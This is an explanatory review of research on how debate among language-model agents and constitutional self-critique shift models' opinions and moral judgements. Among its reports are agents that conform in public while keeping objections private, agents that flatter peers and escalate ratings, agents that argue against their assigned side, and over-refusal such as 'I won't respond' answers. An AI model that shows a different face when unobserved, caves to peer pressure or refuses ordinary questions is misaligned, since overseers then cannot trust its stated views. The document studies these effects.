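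The two cases differ so much because there is a threshold at $\beta J = 1$. Near an even split, $\tanh$ barely changes its input, so each round multiplies the existing majority by $\beta J$ and adds $\beta h$. If $\beta J$ is below 1, the multiplication shrinks the majority, and the small $\beta h$ term keeps the split only slightly uneven. If $\beta J$ is above 1, the majority grows each round until almost all the models share the same opinion.

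Strong conformity also preserves majorities that arise by chance. At $\beta = 1.5$ the equation has another stable outcome at only 9% in favour, and a large group that starts with less than about 42% in favour settles there. Small groups often start on that side by chance. If three independent copies each answer "for" 54% of the time, about 44% of their debates begin with a majority against. The 94% figure therefore applies to a large group that starts evenly split, and the average over many three-copy debates would lean much less. Accordingly, Okawa's version for small groups has a gradual transition rather than a sharp threshold.

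The experiments mainly varied sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words and corresponds to $1/\beta$. In the simplest tests, agents chose between the symbols "O" and "I", or assigned a job to a woman's or a man's name. They saw one another's choices but no arguments. At low temperatures, even a weak preference grew into near-unanimity. Higher temperatures suppressed this effect.

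Part of that effect would occur without conformity, because a low temperature also makes a lone agent more predictable. With $J = 0$ and $h = 0.05$, the equation gives a majority of 54% at $\beta = 1.5$ and 73% at $\beta = 10$. Growth from round to round is better evidence that the agents influence each other, and Okawa found it in two tasks that were more realistic. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended share portfolios. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as judges and compared answers written by those two models.

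At a temperature of 0.1, slight preferences in the first round became a biased consensus within one or two more rounds. The portfolios concentrated on American shares, and the GPT-3.5 panel strongly favoured answers by GPT-3.5. Below a temperature of about 0.5, returns and agreement with human verdicts were also lower. At 0.8 and 1.4, the initial bias had less effect on both tasks. The judging result means the problem can affect labels as well as debates, since judges who confer may be more biased than the same judges voting separately. *When Debate Fails*, by Jeong and colleagues, reports that debate among copies of one model also amplifies its biases in strategic games.

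Okawa's equation also predicts that different agents will restrain each other, because they don't all tip at the same point. Okawa tested this by comparing mixed groups with groups of three identical agents (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3). As Okawa varied the strength and direction of an added lean, the final share choosing one option ranged from 15% to 75% in the uniform groups and from 25% to 60% in the mixed ones. The equation predicted the mixed results well, a fairly demanding test because its parameters were fitted only to uniform groups. Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced bias in the portfolio and judging tasks, though mixing models would do little if they all leaned the same way.

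In the fits to the job-assignment task, DeepSeek had the strongest conformity and the GPT models had negative conformity values. Okawa interprets the negative values as weaker conformity, but taken literally they would mean that the GPT models moved away from the majority. Conformity therefore can't explain drift equally well for every model.

### When debate leaves the average alone

Other assumptions lead to no drift. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats each copy of a model as an urn of balls, with one colour per answer. A copy with six "no" balls and four "yes" balls answers "no" 60% of the time. After each round, the copy reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

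With three identical copies, the expected number of "no" answers is 1.8. The expected chance of a "no" in the next round is then

$$\frac{6 + 1.8}{10 + 3} = 0.6$$

which is where it began. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that it holds whenever the average belief of the copies an agent hears equals its own. Debate may then change any one copy's mind, but across many debates the changes cancel out.

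Their experiments broadly fit this account. Five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B debated questions from seven benchmarks, and the copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds. A majority vote without debate did better than debating. For Qwen, the vote scored 76.9%, against 73.8% for the best form of debate. Six of the benchmarks tested reasoning or knowledge. The seventh asked which of two answers people had preferred, but Qwen scored close to 50% on it with or without debate, so it offers little evidence about values.

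An average that barely changes can hide large shifts in individual debates. In an urn model, an early run of "no" answers makes further "no" answers more likely, so separate debates can settle firmly on different sides. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice. Debate raised Qwen's accuracy only from 88.0% to 89.2%, but when the first majority was wrong, every agent ended up giving that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% when the agents didn't communicate. Averaging over topics can also hide shifts. Llama's overall accuracy rose by half a point, while its score rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions and fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. Opposite shifts on two political topics could cancel out in the same way.

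*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate could lower accuracy over time, as models gave up correct answers to agree with their peers' flawed reasoning.

The urn model's result differs from Okawa's because the default enters the debate differently. In the urn model, the default only determines the starting balls. Okawa's lean $h$ and Brockers and colleagues' attractor $b$ act again in every round, which seems plausible for a language model, since the same network writes every reply. The urn model also assumes that a copy gives equal weight to each answer it reads. If each "no" counted for one and a half balls, the expected chance of a "no" in the example would rise from 60% to about 62% after one round and keep rising in later rounds.

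Choi and colleagues use such an imbalance on purpose. In one experiment, any copy that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate, which raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3% after five rounds. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that giving more weight to confident answers also produces a drift toward the correct answer, provided that confident answers are more likely to be right. On immigration, models might instead be more confident when they give the default opinion.

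The same-party debates of Taubenfeld and colleagues are a problem for the urn model. Two Republican agents with similar views roughly meet the theorem's condition, yet on average they moved toward the default opinion.

### Some models hold their position

Newer models don't all behave like the agents in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten agents one-sentence personas, five firmly for electric vehicle subsidies and five firmly against. After each of 20 rounds of discussion, the agents rated six statements, three in favour of subsidies and three against, so that agreeing with everything produced a neutral score. A control group rated the same statements 20 times without discussion.

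| Model | Still on assigned side after discussion | Average shift with discussion | Average shift without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The shifts are on a scale from −1 to +1. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models, so the personas did not fade on their own. With discussion, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still held their positions, while 20% of the Claude Opus 5 agents crossed to the other side and another 20% seem to have ended exactly in the middle. GPT-4.1 is the oldest of the five models, so being newer or more capable evidently doesn't make a model hold an assigned view.

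In runs with ten agents and milder personas, the spread of opinions among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14 in the control, which had no discussion, and to 0.16 with discussion. Without the control, this convergence would have looked like an effect of the debate. GPT-4.1's spread rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it.

These figures measure how much opinions moved and converged, but not in which direction. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also fitted several equations to the discussions among the milder personas. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the best-fitting equation combined averaging with a tendency to keep the opening view, and needed no shared default. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash's discussions were best described by a pull toward one common position, slightly against subsidies. These results differ from what Probine and colleagues found in open models,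 perhaps because of the topics or prompts as well as the models. The models ranked similarly by how much disagreement remained on a second issue, the four-day working week, but both issues concern economic policy and each experiment had only three to five runs. The experiments provide little evidence about other values, such as the moral theories that group discussion can also push models toward.

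Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, measured the direction of drift more directly. As a baseline for studying how campaigns sway a network of 30 agents, they ran 20 simulations without campaigns for each of eight claims, always from the same distribution of starting opinions. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average stance moved by −0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and by +0.15 on the well-supported claim that vaccination has reduced child deaths. Average stances on the three contested claims, including one about whether remote work lowers productivity, moved least, but all moved toward rejection.

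So the drift mostly followed the evidence, which a developer might welcome on vaccines. It also means that a large drift on factual claims doesn't reliably predict what will happen on a question of values. The variance of the agents' stances fell by 29–45% on all eight claims, and the size of the fall was unrelated to the size or direction of the drift. The instructions told agents to give some weight to their opening opinion, which probably limited both the drift and the loss of variance.

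In the runs with campaigns, Nasim and Fay told one agent to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but 97% of its messages argued the opposite. On child deaths, 58% of the messages from the agent told to attack vaccination defended it. On the contested claims, the agents followed their instructions in at least 76% of messages. Agents could argue against their assigned side in any debate, so a developer who assigns two debaters to each side may still get a transcript in which most of the arguments favour one side, even before any debater changes position.

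The tone also changes over a long conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compared the first three turns of conversations between models with turns 18 to 20. Average scores rose from 0.279 to 0.688 for agreement with the previous speaker, but fell from 0.157 to 0.061 for rebuttal and from 0.387 to 0.098 for hedging. A training set built from final turns would therefore contain more agreement and less hedging than one built from whole debates, even if the models' positions had stayed the same.

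## How group discussion changes models' moral judgements

The pull toward a default opinion explains why copies playing partisans become more moderate, but not why copies with no assigned view move away from the default on some moral dilemmas. When copies of a model discuss whether to harm one person to save several, they tend to find the harm more acceptable than a single copy does. None of the experiments on this trained a model on the resulting text, so they show what deliberation data might contain, but not how much of it a model would learn.

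### Accepting more harm for the greater good

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) uses dilemmas that set a good overall outcome against a moral rule. A utilitarian judgement favours the act that produces the most welfare, while a deontological one prioritises rules such as the ban on killing. In one dilemma, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop it. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life in the impersonal version.

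The six models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of one model discussed the case for six rounds and rated the act at every turn. Their instructions were to work toward a consensus and adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

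The researchers estimated the effect of the group with a regression for ordered ratings. Leaving out the terms for individual dilemmas and repetitions, it is

$$\log\frac{P(Y>k)}{P(Y\le k)} = \beta\,G - \kappa_k$$

where $Y$ is the rating, $k$ a point on the scale, $\kappa_k$ a constant for that point, and $G$ is 1 for groups and 0 for solo answers. In personal dilemmas, $\beta$ was 0.594, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If 30% of solo ratings were above 4, about 44% of group ratings would be. Impersonal dilemmas showed no significant change, and pairs did not differ significantly from triads. The researchers' later conference poster puts the personal effect at 0.635.

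Estimates for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3, a roughly fivefold increase in the odds for Gemma 3. The effect for GPT-4.1 was significant only in larger groups. The models moved in different directions on a separate set of dilemmas about harmful acts and omissions, so the shift doesn't extend to every kind of moral conflict.

In one published transcript, two copies of a model discuss a wartime parent who must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. Their ratings rose over twelve turns: 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Their private ratings afterwards were 7 and 6. In the early turns, the copies raise a relevant point, that the parent acts under coercion. Later, they mostly repeat earlier sentences, praise each other's reflections and question whether the score is still too low. This is only one transcript, but an automated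 analysis of the texts found fewer markers of reasoning and hedging in the discussions than in solo arguments. The share of arguments that a classifier labelled as expressing disgust also fell, from 39% to 19%.

Models in groups also wrote more than models working alone and were instructed to agree, so some of the effect may come from extra reflection or from the pressure to reach a consensus.

Group composition mattered too. In follow-up experiments, Keshmirian and colleagues found a shift of +0.29 for pairs of the same model, −0.30 for pairs of different models and +1.40 for pairs of different sizes. They also instructed some agents to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. Pairs of deontologists became more utilitarian as they talked, which compromise between them can't explain. Mixed pairs became less utilitarian. A developer could therefore get a shift in either direction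 from the same dilemmas, depending on how they grouped the models.

### How the shift differs from the one in human groups

Human groups can show a similar shift. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) describes an experiment in which people's agreed verdicts were more utilitarian than their individual ones. Their individual judgements did not change after the discussion, so they had agreed to verdicts they did not necessarily share. A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a computational model to test whether groups care more about outcomes, care less about norms, or are less reluctant to act. Keshmirian and colleagues report that only sensitivity to outcomes had risen.

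They gave the language models the same kind of test, using scenarios that varied in whether the best outcome required acting or doing nothing, and in whether it broke a norm. A group that gives more weight to outcomes after discussion should move toward the best outcome in every scenario, while a group that gives less weight to norms should move mainly where the best outcome breaks one.

The effect of discussion varied by model. According to the poster, Llama 3.3 groups preferred the best overall outcome even when it broke a norm, while Gemma 3 groups preferred it only when it broke no norm. Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more willing to act when acting did more good, and Qwen2.5 groups barely changed outside the personal dilemmas.

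These explanations are less certain than the shift itself. The preprint described GPT-4.1 groups as willing to make exceptions to rules when the gain was large, whereas the poster describes them as more impartial and focused on outcomes. The preprint's text also says that groups showed more impartial concern for everyone's welfare, but its table shows that this concern was lower in groups than in solo responses for five of the six models.

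Human groups do not always become more utilitarian either. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the share of utilitarian judgements fell from 52.9% for intuitive answers to 43.7% after individual deliberation and 37.0% after group discussion. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* found that adults more often chose not to act in groups than alone, while adolescents made similar choices in both settings.

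### Everyday dilemmas and the order of speaking

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested models on everyday conflicts. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. Pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave verdicts simultaneously, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. The instructions told models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to change their answer merely to agree.

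| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The last column shows percentages of all dilemmas, including those on which the models agreed from the start. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on 339 dilemmas, and on those Claude changed its verdict 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 9% of the time. At least 214 of their 245 later agreements must therefore have been on GPT-4.1's opening verdict. GPT-4.1's opening verdicts were usually lenient, clearing the poster of blame in 79% of dilemmas, compared with 56% for Claude. A training set of agreed verdicts would reflect much of that leniency, because GPT-4.1 rarely changed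 its verdict.

When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 behaved very differently. If Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in agreement within one round. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, only 40% did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated two tendencies by modelling the score of each possible verdict $v$ as

$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v=v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\,n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\,n_v^{\text{within}}$$

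A higher score makes a verdict more likely. The terms $\theta_{mv}$ and $\phi_{dv}$ account for model $m$'s general tendency to give verdict $v$ and for the facts of dilemma $d$. The inertia term, $\alpha_m$, applies only to the verdict the model gave in the previous round. The two $\gamma$ terms measure conformity, using $n_v^{\text{prev}}$, the number of times $v$ appeared in earlier rounds, and $n_v^{\text{within}}$, the number of times other models have already given it in the current round.

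GPT-4.1 tended to keep a verdict it had already given and to copy one it heard before giving its own. The odds that it gave a verdict rose by a factor of 8.3 if it had given that verdict before, and by a factor of 9.2 if it had heard another model give it earlier in the same round. For Gemini, the factors were 2.8 and 5.2. For Claude, they were 4.4 and 1.03, so hearing another model's verdict earlier in the round had almost no effect on its own.

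In three-model debates, GPT-4.1 steered the discussion toward clearing the poster of blame in over 70% of dilemmas when it spoke first and Claude spoke last. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. If a developer always used the same speaking order, that order alone would consistently bias the data.

The debates also changed the stated reasons. A classifier labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values. GPT-4.1's explanations more often cited personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude's and Gemini's more often cited constructive or empathetic dialogue. When Claude or Gemini changed a verdict, its explanation often shifted towards GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty too. The overlap in values grew by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, compared with 6–17% in debates that stayed deadlocked. The classifier's labels overlapped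 only moderately with a human's, so these figures are better evidence about averages than about any one explanation.

Changing the instructions altered how often models revised their verdicts, but GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and they note that newer reasoning models may behave differently.

### Group verdicts and human preferences

A developer might accept a shift if it brought models closer to people's moral views. Todorov, Müller and colleagues tested whether debate did so in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. They used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Five different models voted privately on 1,000 such dilemmas. When they disagreed, they debated in random order until they were unanimous or had finished five rounds.

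The comparison uses the average marginal component effect, which *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the average change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. For species, the effect among people was about 0.6, meaning they were about 60 percentage points more likely to spare a group of humans than a group of animals. Across nine factors, Todorov and colleagues found an average gap between models and people of 0.209 for the models' first votes and 0.315 for their group verdicts.

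During debate, the models turned graded preferences into near-absolute rules. On whether to save humans or animals, their pooled first votes came within 0.03 of the human figure, but after debate they almost always saved the humans. They also moved further from human preferences on social status and the number of lives, though closer on age and gender. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that single models already state more extreme preferences than people on these dilemmas.

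How much debate appears to widen the gap between models and people depends on the baseline. Pooling the models' first votes makes the starting gap smaller because opposite errors cancel. Measured individually, the five models started with an average gap of 0.277, so debate moved them away from people by only about 0.04 on average, and Qwen accounted for nearly all of that. Requiring one verdict per dilemma also makes preferences stronger even if no model is persuaded, just as labelling by majority exaggerates a lean. Comparing debate with a simple majority vote on the first answers would show how much the arguments contributed.

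Starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of changing its vote by about 27, which is better evidence of pressure. Qwen was often in the minority. It began closest to human preferences but ended about as far from them as the other models.

### Peer pressure in 2026 models

No published study seems to have repeated the utilitarian experiment on models released in 2026. The closest is *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), which included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max. A model first rated one of 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. The researchers assigned three copies of the model to support or oppose that rating, and the model read their arguments before rating the dilemma again.

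Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more peers opposed them. The five more capable models kept or gained confidence even when two of their three peers opposed them. When all three opposed them, the more capable models abandoned their initial answer in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the smaller models. But the probability of GPT-5.4's initial answer fell by 0.38 in that case, about as much as for the smaller models.

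Wang and Koch also found that models move readily toward a nearby rating and resist a distant one. Most of the newer models began to resist when the other rating was about four points from their own. The ratings in the wartime transcript rose one point at a time, so a discussion may be able to lead a model in small steps to a rating it would have rejected at the start. This is a conjecture, because Wang and Koch didn't run long discussions or record whether the changes favoured the greater good.

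### Could the shift be an improvement?

Discussion is supposed to change minds, and an answer isn't right just because a model gave it alone. Keshmirian and colleagues consider some of the possible mechanisms easier to defend than others, such as impartiality, which courts also aim at. A solo answer may also depend on how the question is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) examined the trolley problem, in which diverting a trolley kills one person and saves several. It traced GPT-4o's low rate of utilitarian answers to safety refusals triggered by the question "Should I...?" When the prompt asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models tended to give the utilitarian answer. Discussion might therefore bring out a judgement that the model already gives when a question doesn't trigger a refusal.

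This is a serious objection to treating every shift as an error. Todorov and colleagues likewise decline to call the group verdicts in their study morally worse. But more deliberation doesn't guarantee better conduct. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), adding deliberation slightly weakened the match between values and actions in every model except Gemini 3 Flash.

These experiments can't settle the moral question of whether utilitarian verdicts are better. But several tests provide evidence on whether a verdict responds to reasons. Who speaks first doesn't affect how good an argument is, so it shouldn't affect a verdict based on reasons.

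| Test | Sign of an artefact | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the speaking order | The verdict depends on who spoke first | Sachdeva and van Nuenen |
| Reverse the starting positions | The group ends wherever most members began | Keshmirian and colleagues and Wang and Koch, in part |
| Reword the question | The judgement changes although the case is the same | Himmelreich and Wang and Koch, on models answering alone |
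| Ask privately after the discussion | Members return to their earlier judgements | Keshmirian and colleagues |
| Compare with human deliberation | Models shift where people discussing the same cases do not | Keshmirian and colleagues, using earlier human studies |

The everyday-dilemma debates clearly fail the first test. Todorov and colleagues randomised the speaking order, which stops one speaker from always having the advantage but doesn't measure how large that advantage is.

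Reversing the starting positions gives a less decisive result. If groups that start at 2 and groups that start at 6 both end at 5, they may have found the same good argument, or the model may default to 5. Assigned views can also affect where a debate ends. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had models with different personas debate 131 relationship dilemmas, and found that political ideology and personality had the strongest influence on both opening stances and outcomes.

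Rewording a dilemma can change a model's rating even without a discussion. Wang and Koch tried three wordings of a sample of their dilemmas, and a model's most likely rating was the same for all three in only 50–75% of the dilemmas. In the utilitarian experiment, a high number always meant "acceptable", so a tendency to raise scores could be mistaken for a moral shift. Scores on impersonal dilemmas stayed flat, which is some evidence against this explanation. Asking models how *un*acceptable the act is would test it directly.

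Comparing models with people also has limits. Todorov and colleagues had no data on human verdicts after discussion, and in other studies human groups have shifted in both directions. There would be more reason to call a shift an improvement if it passed every test, but it would still be unintended drift if the developer hadn't chosen it.

### Public consensus and private reflection

Suppose three copies of a model each rate an act 3 when alone, agree on 5 in discussion, and return to 3 when asked privately afterwards. Training the model on the agreed answers would teach it a rating that no copy gave in private, while training it on the later private answers would leave its average rating about the same. If the private ratings had also risen to 5, both datasets would push the model towards 5.

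According to *Believed but Not Said* (2026), most studies that question models both publicly and privately find that they go along with the group in public but give their original opinion in private. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that agents that had given in to a majority on factual questions still represented the premise behind their original answer.

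Public messages can also contain reasons that an agent gives only after it has conceded. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes an agent that objected to a promotion but switched to recommending it on its second turn. Its later public messages presented the promotion as good for the organisation, while its off-the-record answers still raised the objection. Fine-tuning on the public messages would teach a model to write the justification and leave out the objection.

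Private answers aren't always safer than public ones. *Believed but Not Said* found that when one participant kept repeating a false claim, the other agents often adopted it privately but rarely endorsed it in public. A developer who checked only the public messages would miss most of the cases where agents adopted the claim, and one who trained on the private reflections would be training the model on it.

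Studies also differ in what they mean by a "private" opinion. In the utilitarian experiment, each copy had the whole discussion in its prompt when it wrote its private rating. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) instead collected private opinions before the discussion, in a separate context with no group history. Using a separate context after the discussion would reveal little, because discussion doesn't change a model's weights, and a copy with no record of it would give its default opinion again. Only training could make the model give the group's judgement to a user who never saw the debate.

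## Self-critique against written principles

A model can also deliberate alone, by criticising and revising its own drafts. Developers usually guide it with a list of written principles, known as a constitution, to change the model's values. Only changes that the principles didn't call for therefore count as unintended drift. Several studies trained models on data produced this way, so their evidence is closer to actual drift than that from the experiments on group discussion. Only one of the studies below compared the trained models' stances on political questions.

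### From draft to trained model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful answers. The steps below apply it to one of their test questions, "How do we get rid of homeless people?" The principles are real, but the drafts, critiques and scores are hypothetical.

1. A model with training only in helpfulness writes a draft. It suggests clearing tents, fining people who sleep outdoors and buying them bus tickets to other towns.
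2. A program draws one of 16 critique principles at random. This one directs the model to look for offensive content and for harmful assumptions in the user's question. The model criticises the fines and the phrase "get rid of".
3. The model rewrites the draft in light of the critique. It now recommends shelters and addiction treatment, plus a ban on street camping whenever shelter beds are free.
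4. The program draws a new principle for each of three more rounds. One calls for the kind of answer a caring friend or therapist would give, and the model drops the camping ban.
5. SFT trains a pretrained model to give the revised answers, without showing it the critiques.
6. The fine-tuned model answers the question twice. One answer recommends housing and treatment, and the other adds the camping ban. An AI judge compares them under a principle from a second list of 16, such as choosing the answer "least likely to offend a socially-aware audience". It gives the first answer a 70% chance of being better.
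7. A reward model learns from these percentages and from human judgements of helpfulness, and then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues ran the method on 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with four revisions for each prompt. They trained the reward model on the same number of AI-labelled pairs and 135,296 human-labelled pairs. Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than models trained entirely on human feedback, and it rarely refused to discuss a topic.

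### Intended change and side effects

A comparison model trained on human feedback answered the homelessness question with "I'm sorry. I won't respond". Bai and colleagues wanted to end such evasion, and their new model engaged with the question. It objected to the wording, recommended affordable housing and support services, and called any effort to force people into shelters "both unethical and illegal". The principles were meant to produce this sort of objection to a hostile question, but none of the 32 mentions compulsory shelter, which is a disputed policy.

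One answer can't establish drift, and the comparison model might have given the same opinion if it hadn't refused. Both models recommended alternatives when asked about plastic straws, so a model can evidently learn to express such opinions without a constitution. To isolate the constitution's effect, a developer would need to compare the distribution of the model's stances before and after training, both on topics the principles were meant to affect and on others.

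### Which principles, and how often

The judge's average verdict on a pair of answers depends on which answer each principle favours and on how often the program draws that principle. If the program draws principle $k$ with probability $w_k$, and the judge then prefers the answer without the camping ban with probability $p_k$, the average is

$$\bar p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Suppose 12 of 16 principles leave the judge evenly split between two answers, while the other four all call for kindness and lead it to prefer the kinder answer 80% of the time. If each principle is sampled equally often, the judge prefers the kinder answer 57.5% of the time on average. If the developer adds four paraphrases of the kindness principles, that average rises to 62%, even though the list contains no new idea.

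The original constitution contains this kind of repetition. Bai and colleagues describe many of their critique principles as quite similar, and eight of the 16 concern racism, sexism or other social bias. If four principles were drawn independently for each prompt, about 94% of prompts would get at least one of those eight.

Even a principle that appears only once can affect many answers. One critique principle concerns suitability for young children, and about 23% of prompts would be critiqued under it. In one published example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. By the third revision, the answer condemned theft as illegal and unethical and suggested food banks. The fourth critique objected that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children, and the model removed that point, although nothing in the question suggested that a child had asked it.

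Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. That is reassuring about harmlessness, but the scores could stay the same even if the model's view of compulsory shelter changed.

The researchers also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. Its verdicts were then close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the verdicts to between 40% and 60%. This weakens a preference without reversing it, so a 95% verdict for one answer becomes 60% for the same answer.

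### How the wording matters

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 185 principles one at a time. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, used each principle to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations for which human choices were available. On average, the model agreed with people 57.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Positive wording, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable", multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.27. If negatively worded principles matched people's choices 55% of the time, positively worded ones would match about 61% of the time.

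The researchers then trained one model on AI preferences based on 58 of Anthropic's principles. For each principle, another copy of Llama-3-8B compared this model's answers with those of the untrained baseline on 300 prompts. The trained model won 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding aggression, but only 25.7% on friendliness and 24.7% on a principle about putting humanity first. Averaged over all 58 principles, it won 45.5%, so by this measure the training left it slightly worse at following them overall.

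The loss of friendliness alongside the gain in caution looks like a side effect, since the constitution called for both. The cause is less clear. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than broad, positive ideals. But the prohibitions also covered different subjects from the positive principles, mostly caution and cultural sensitivity, and the lowest score (23.3%) was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. The judge was also a small model, and may have judged friendliness differently than a person would.

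A second model, trained on only 15 of the 58 principles, scored within six percentage points of the first on each of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring principles. With 300 prompts, random error could explain much of a six-point gap. The 15 principles were chosen to represent the main themes of the full list, so dropping a different 43 might have made more difference.

### What a vague principle comes to mean

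*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a model could learn from one broad idea. Its nine principles all amounted to choosing the answer that was best for humanity. An AI judge applied them to 97,706 pairs of answers to questions about traits such as a desire for power or survival. One reward model learned only from the judge's choices, and a second also learned from an equal number of human judgements of helpfulness. A third used the original constitution with the same human judgements.

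Three copies of a partly trained 175-billion-parameter model then went through reinforcement learning on the same prompts, each with a different reward model. Differences between the resulting models should therefore come mostly from the reward models, although there was only one training run per reward model.

Both models trained on what was good for humanity expressed much less desire for power or survival, as the researchers had intended. They also became neutral on nearly every test of personality, religion, politics and ethics. In full answers, for example, both declined to give an opinion on the statement "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country". Models trained on the original constitution or only on helpfulness generally expressed stronger preferences across the tests.

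None of the nine principles mentions politics. Several favour answers in which an AI has no interests of its own, and the models may have extended this to having no opinions. Many developers would welcome the result, but here it seems to have been a by-product. Two separately trained models changed in the same way, which makes this the best evidence in this group of studies that training on AI labels can change political stances the principles don't mention.

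The test format could easily have hidden the change. When restricted to yes or no, both models answered "No" to statements like the one about immigrants, which a researcher might count as opposition. Their full answers were nearly neutral. The model whose training included helpfulness data declined to take a position but described welcoming immigrants as an important human value. A classifier could reasonably label that answer neutral or mildly supportive.

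Specific principles gave better control over the traits they named but left gaps. When asked whether it had a right to self-identity, the model trained on the original constitution replied that AI systems have some basic rights to define a sense of self. The other two models denied having such rights or opinions. The original principles focused on harms such as toxicity and illegal advice, so they gave the judge little guidance on that question.

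When a principle is vague, the judge has to interpret it. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the interpretation probably comes from the judge's pretraining data and will vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the result may favour perspectives well represented in those data, and that developers may struggle to notice this before deployment. On immigration, one judge could take "best for humanity" to mean free movement and another could take it to mean stable institutions, so they could both follow the principle and still produce opposite labels.

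### A critic that always looks for harm

Critique principles that presuppose one kind of fault can steer a model toward finding it. Four of Bai and colleagues' 16 critique principles call for the "strongest argument" against the answer or for improving it, and about 68% of prompts would be critiqued under at least one of these over four rounds. None of the principles has the model check whether the answer is already too cautious or unfair to one side of a political dispute. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated.

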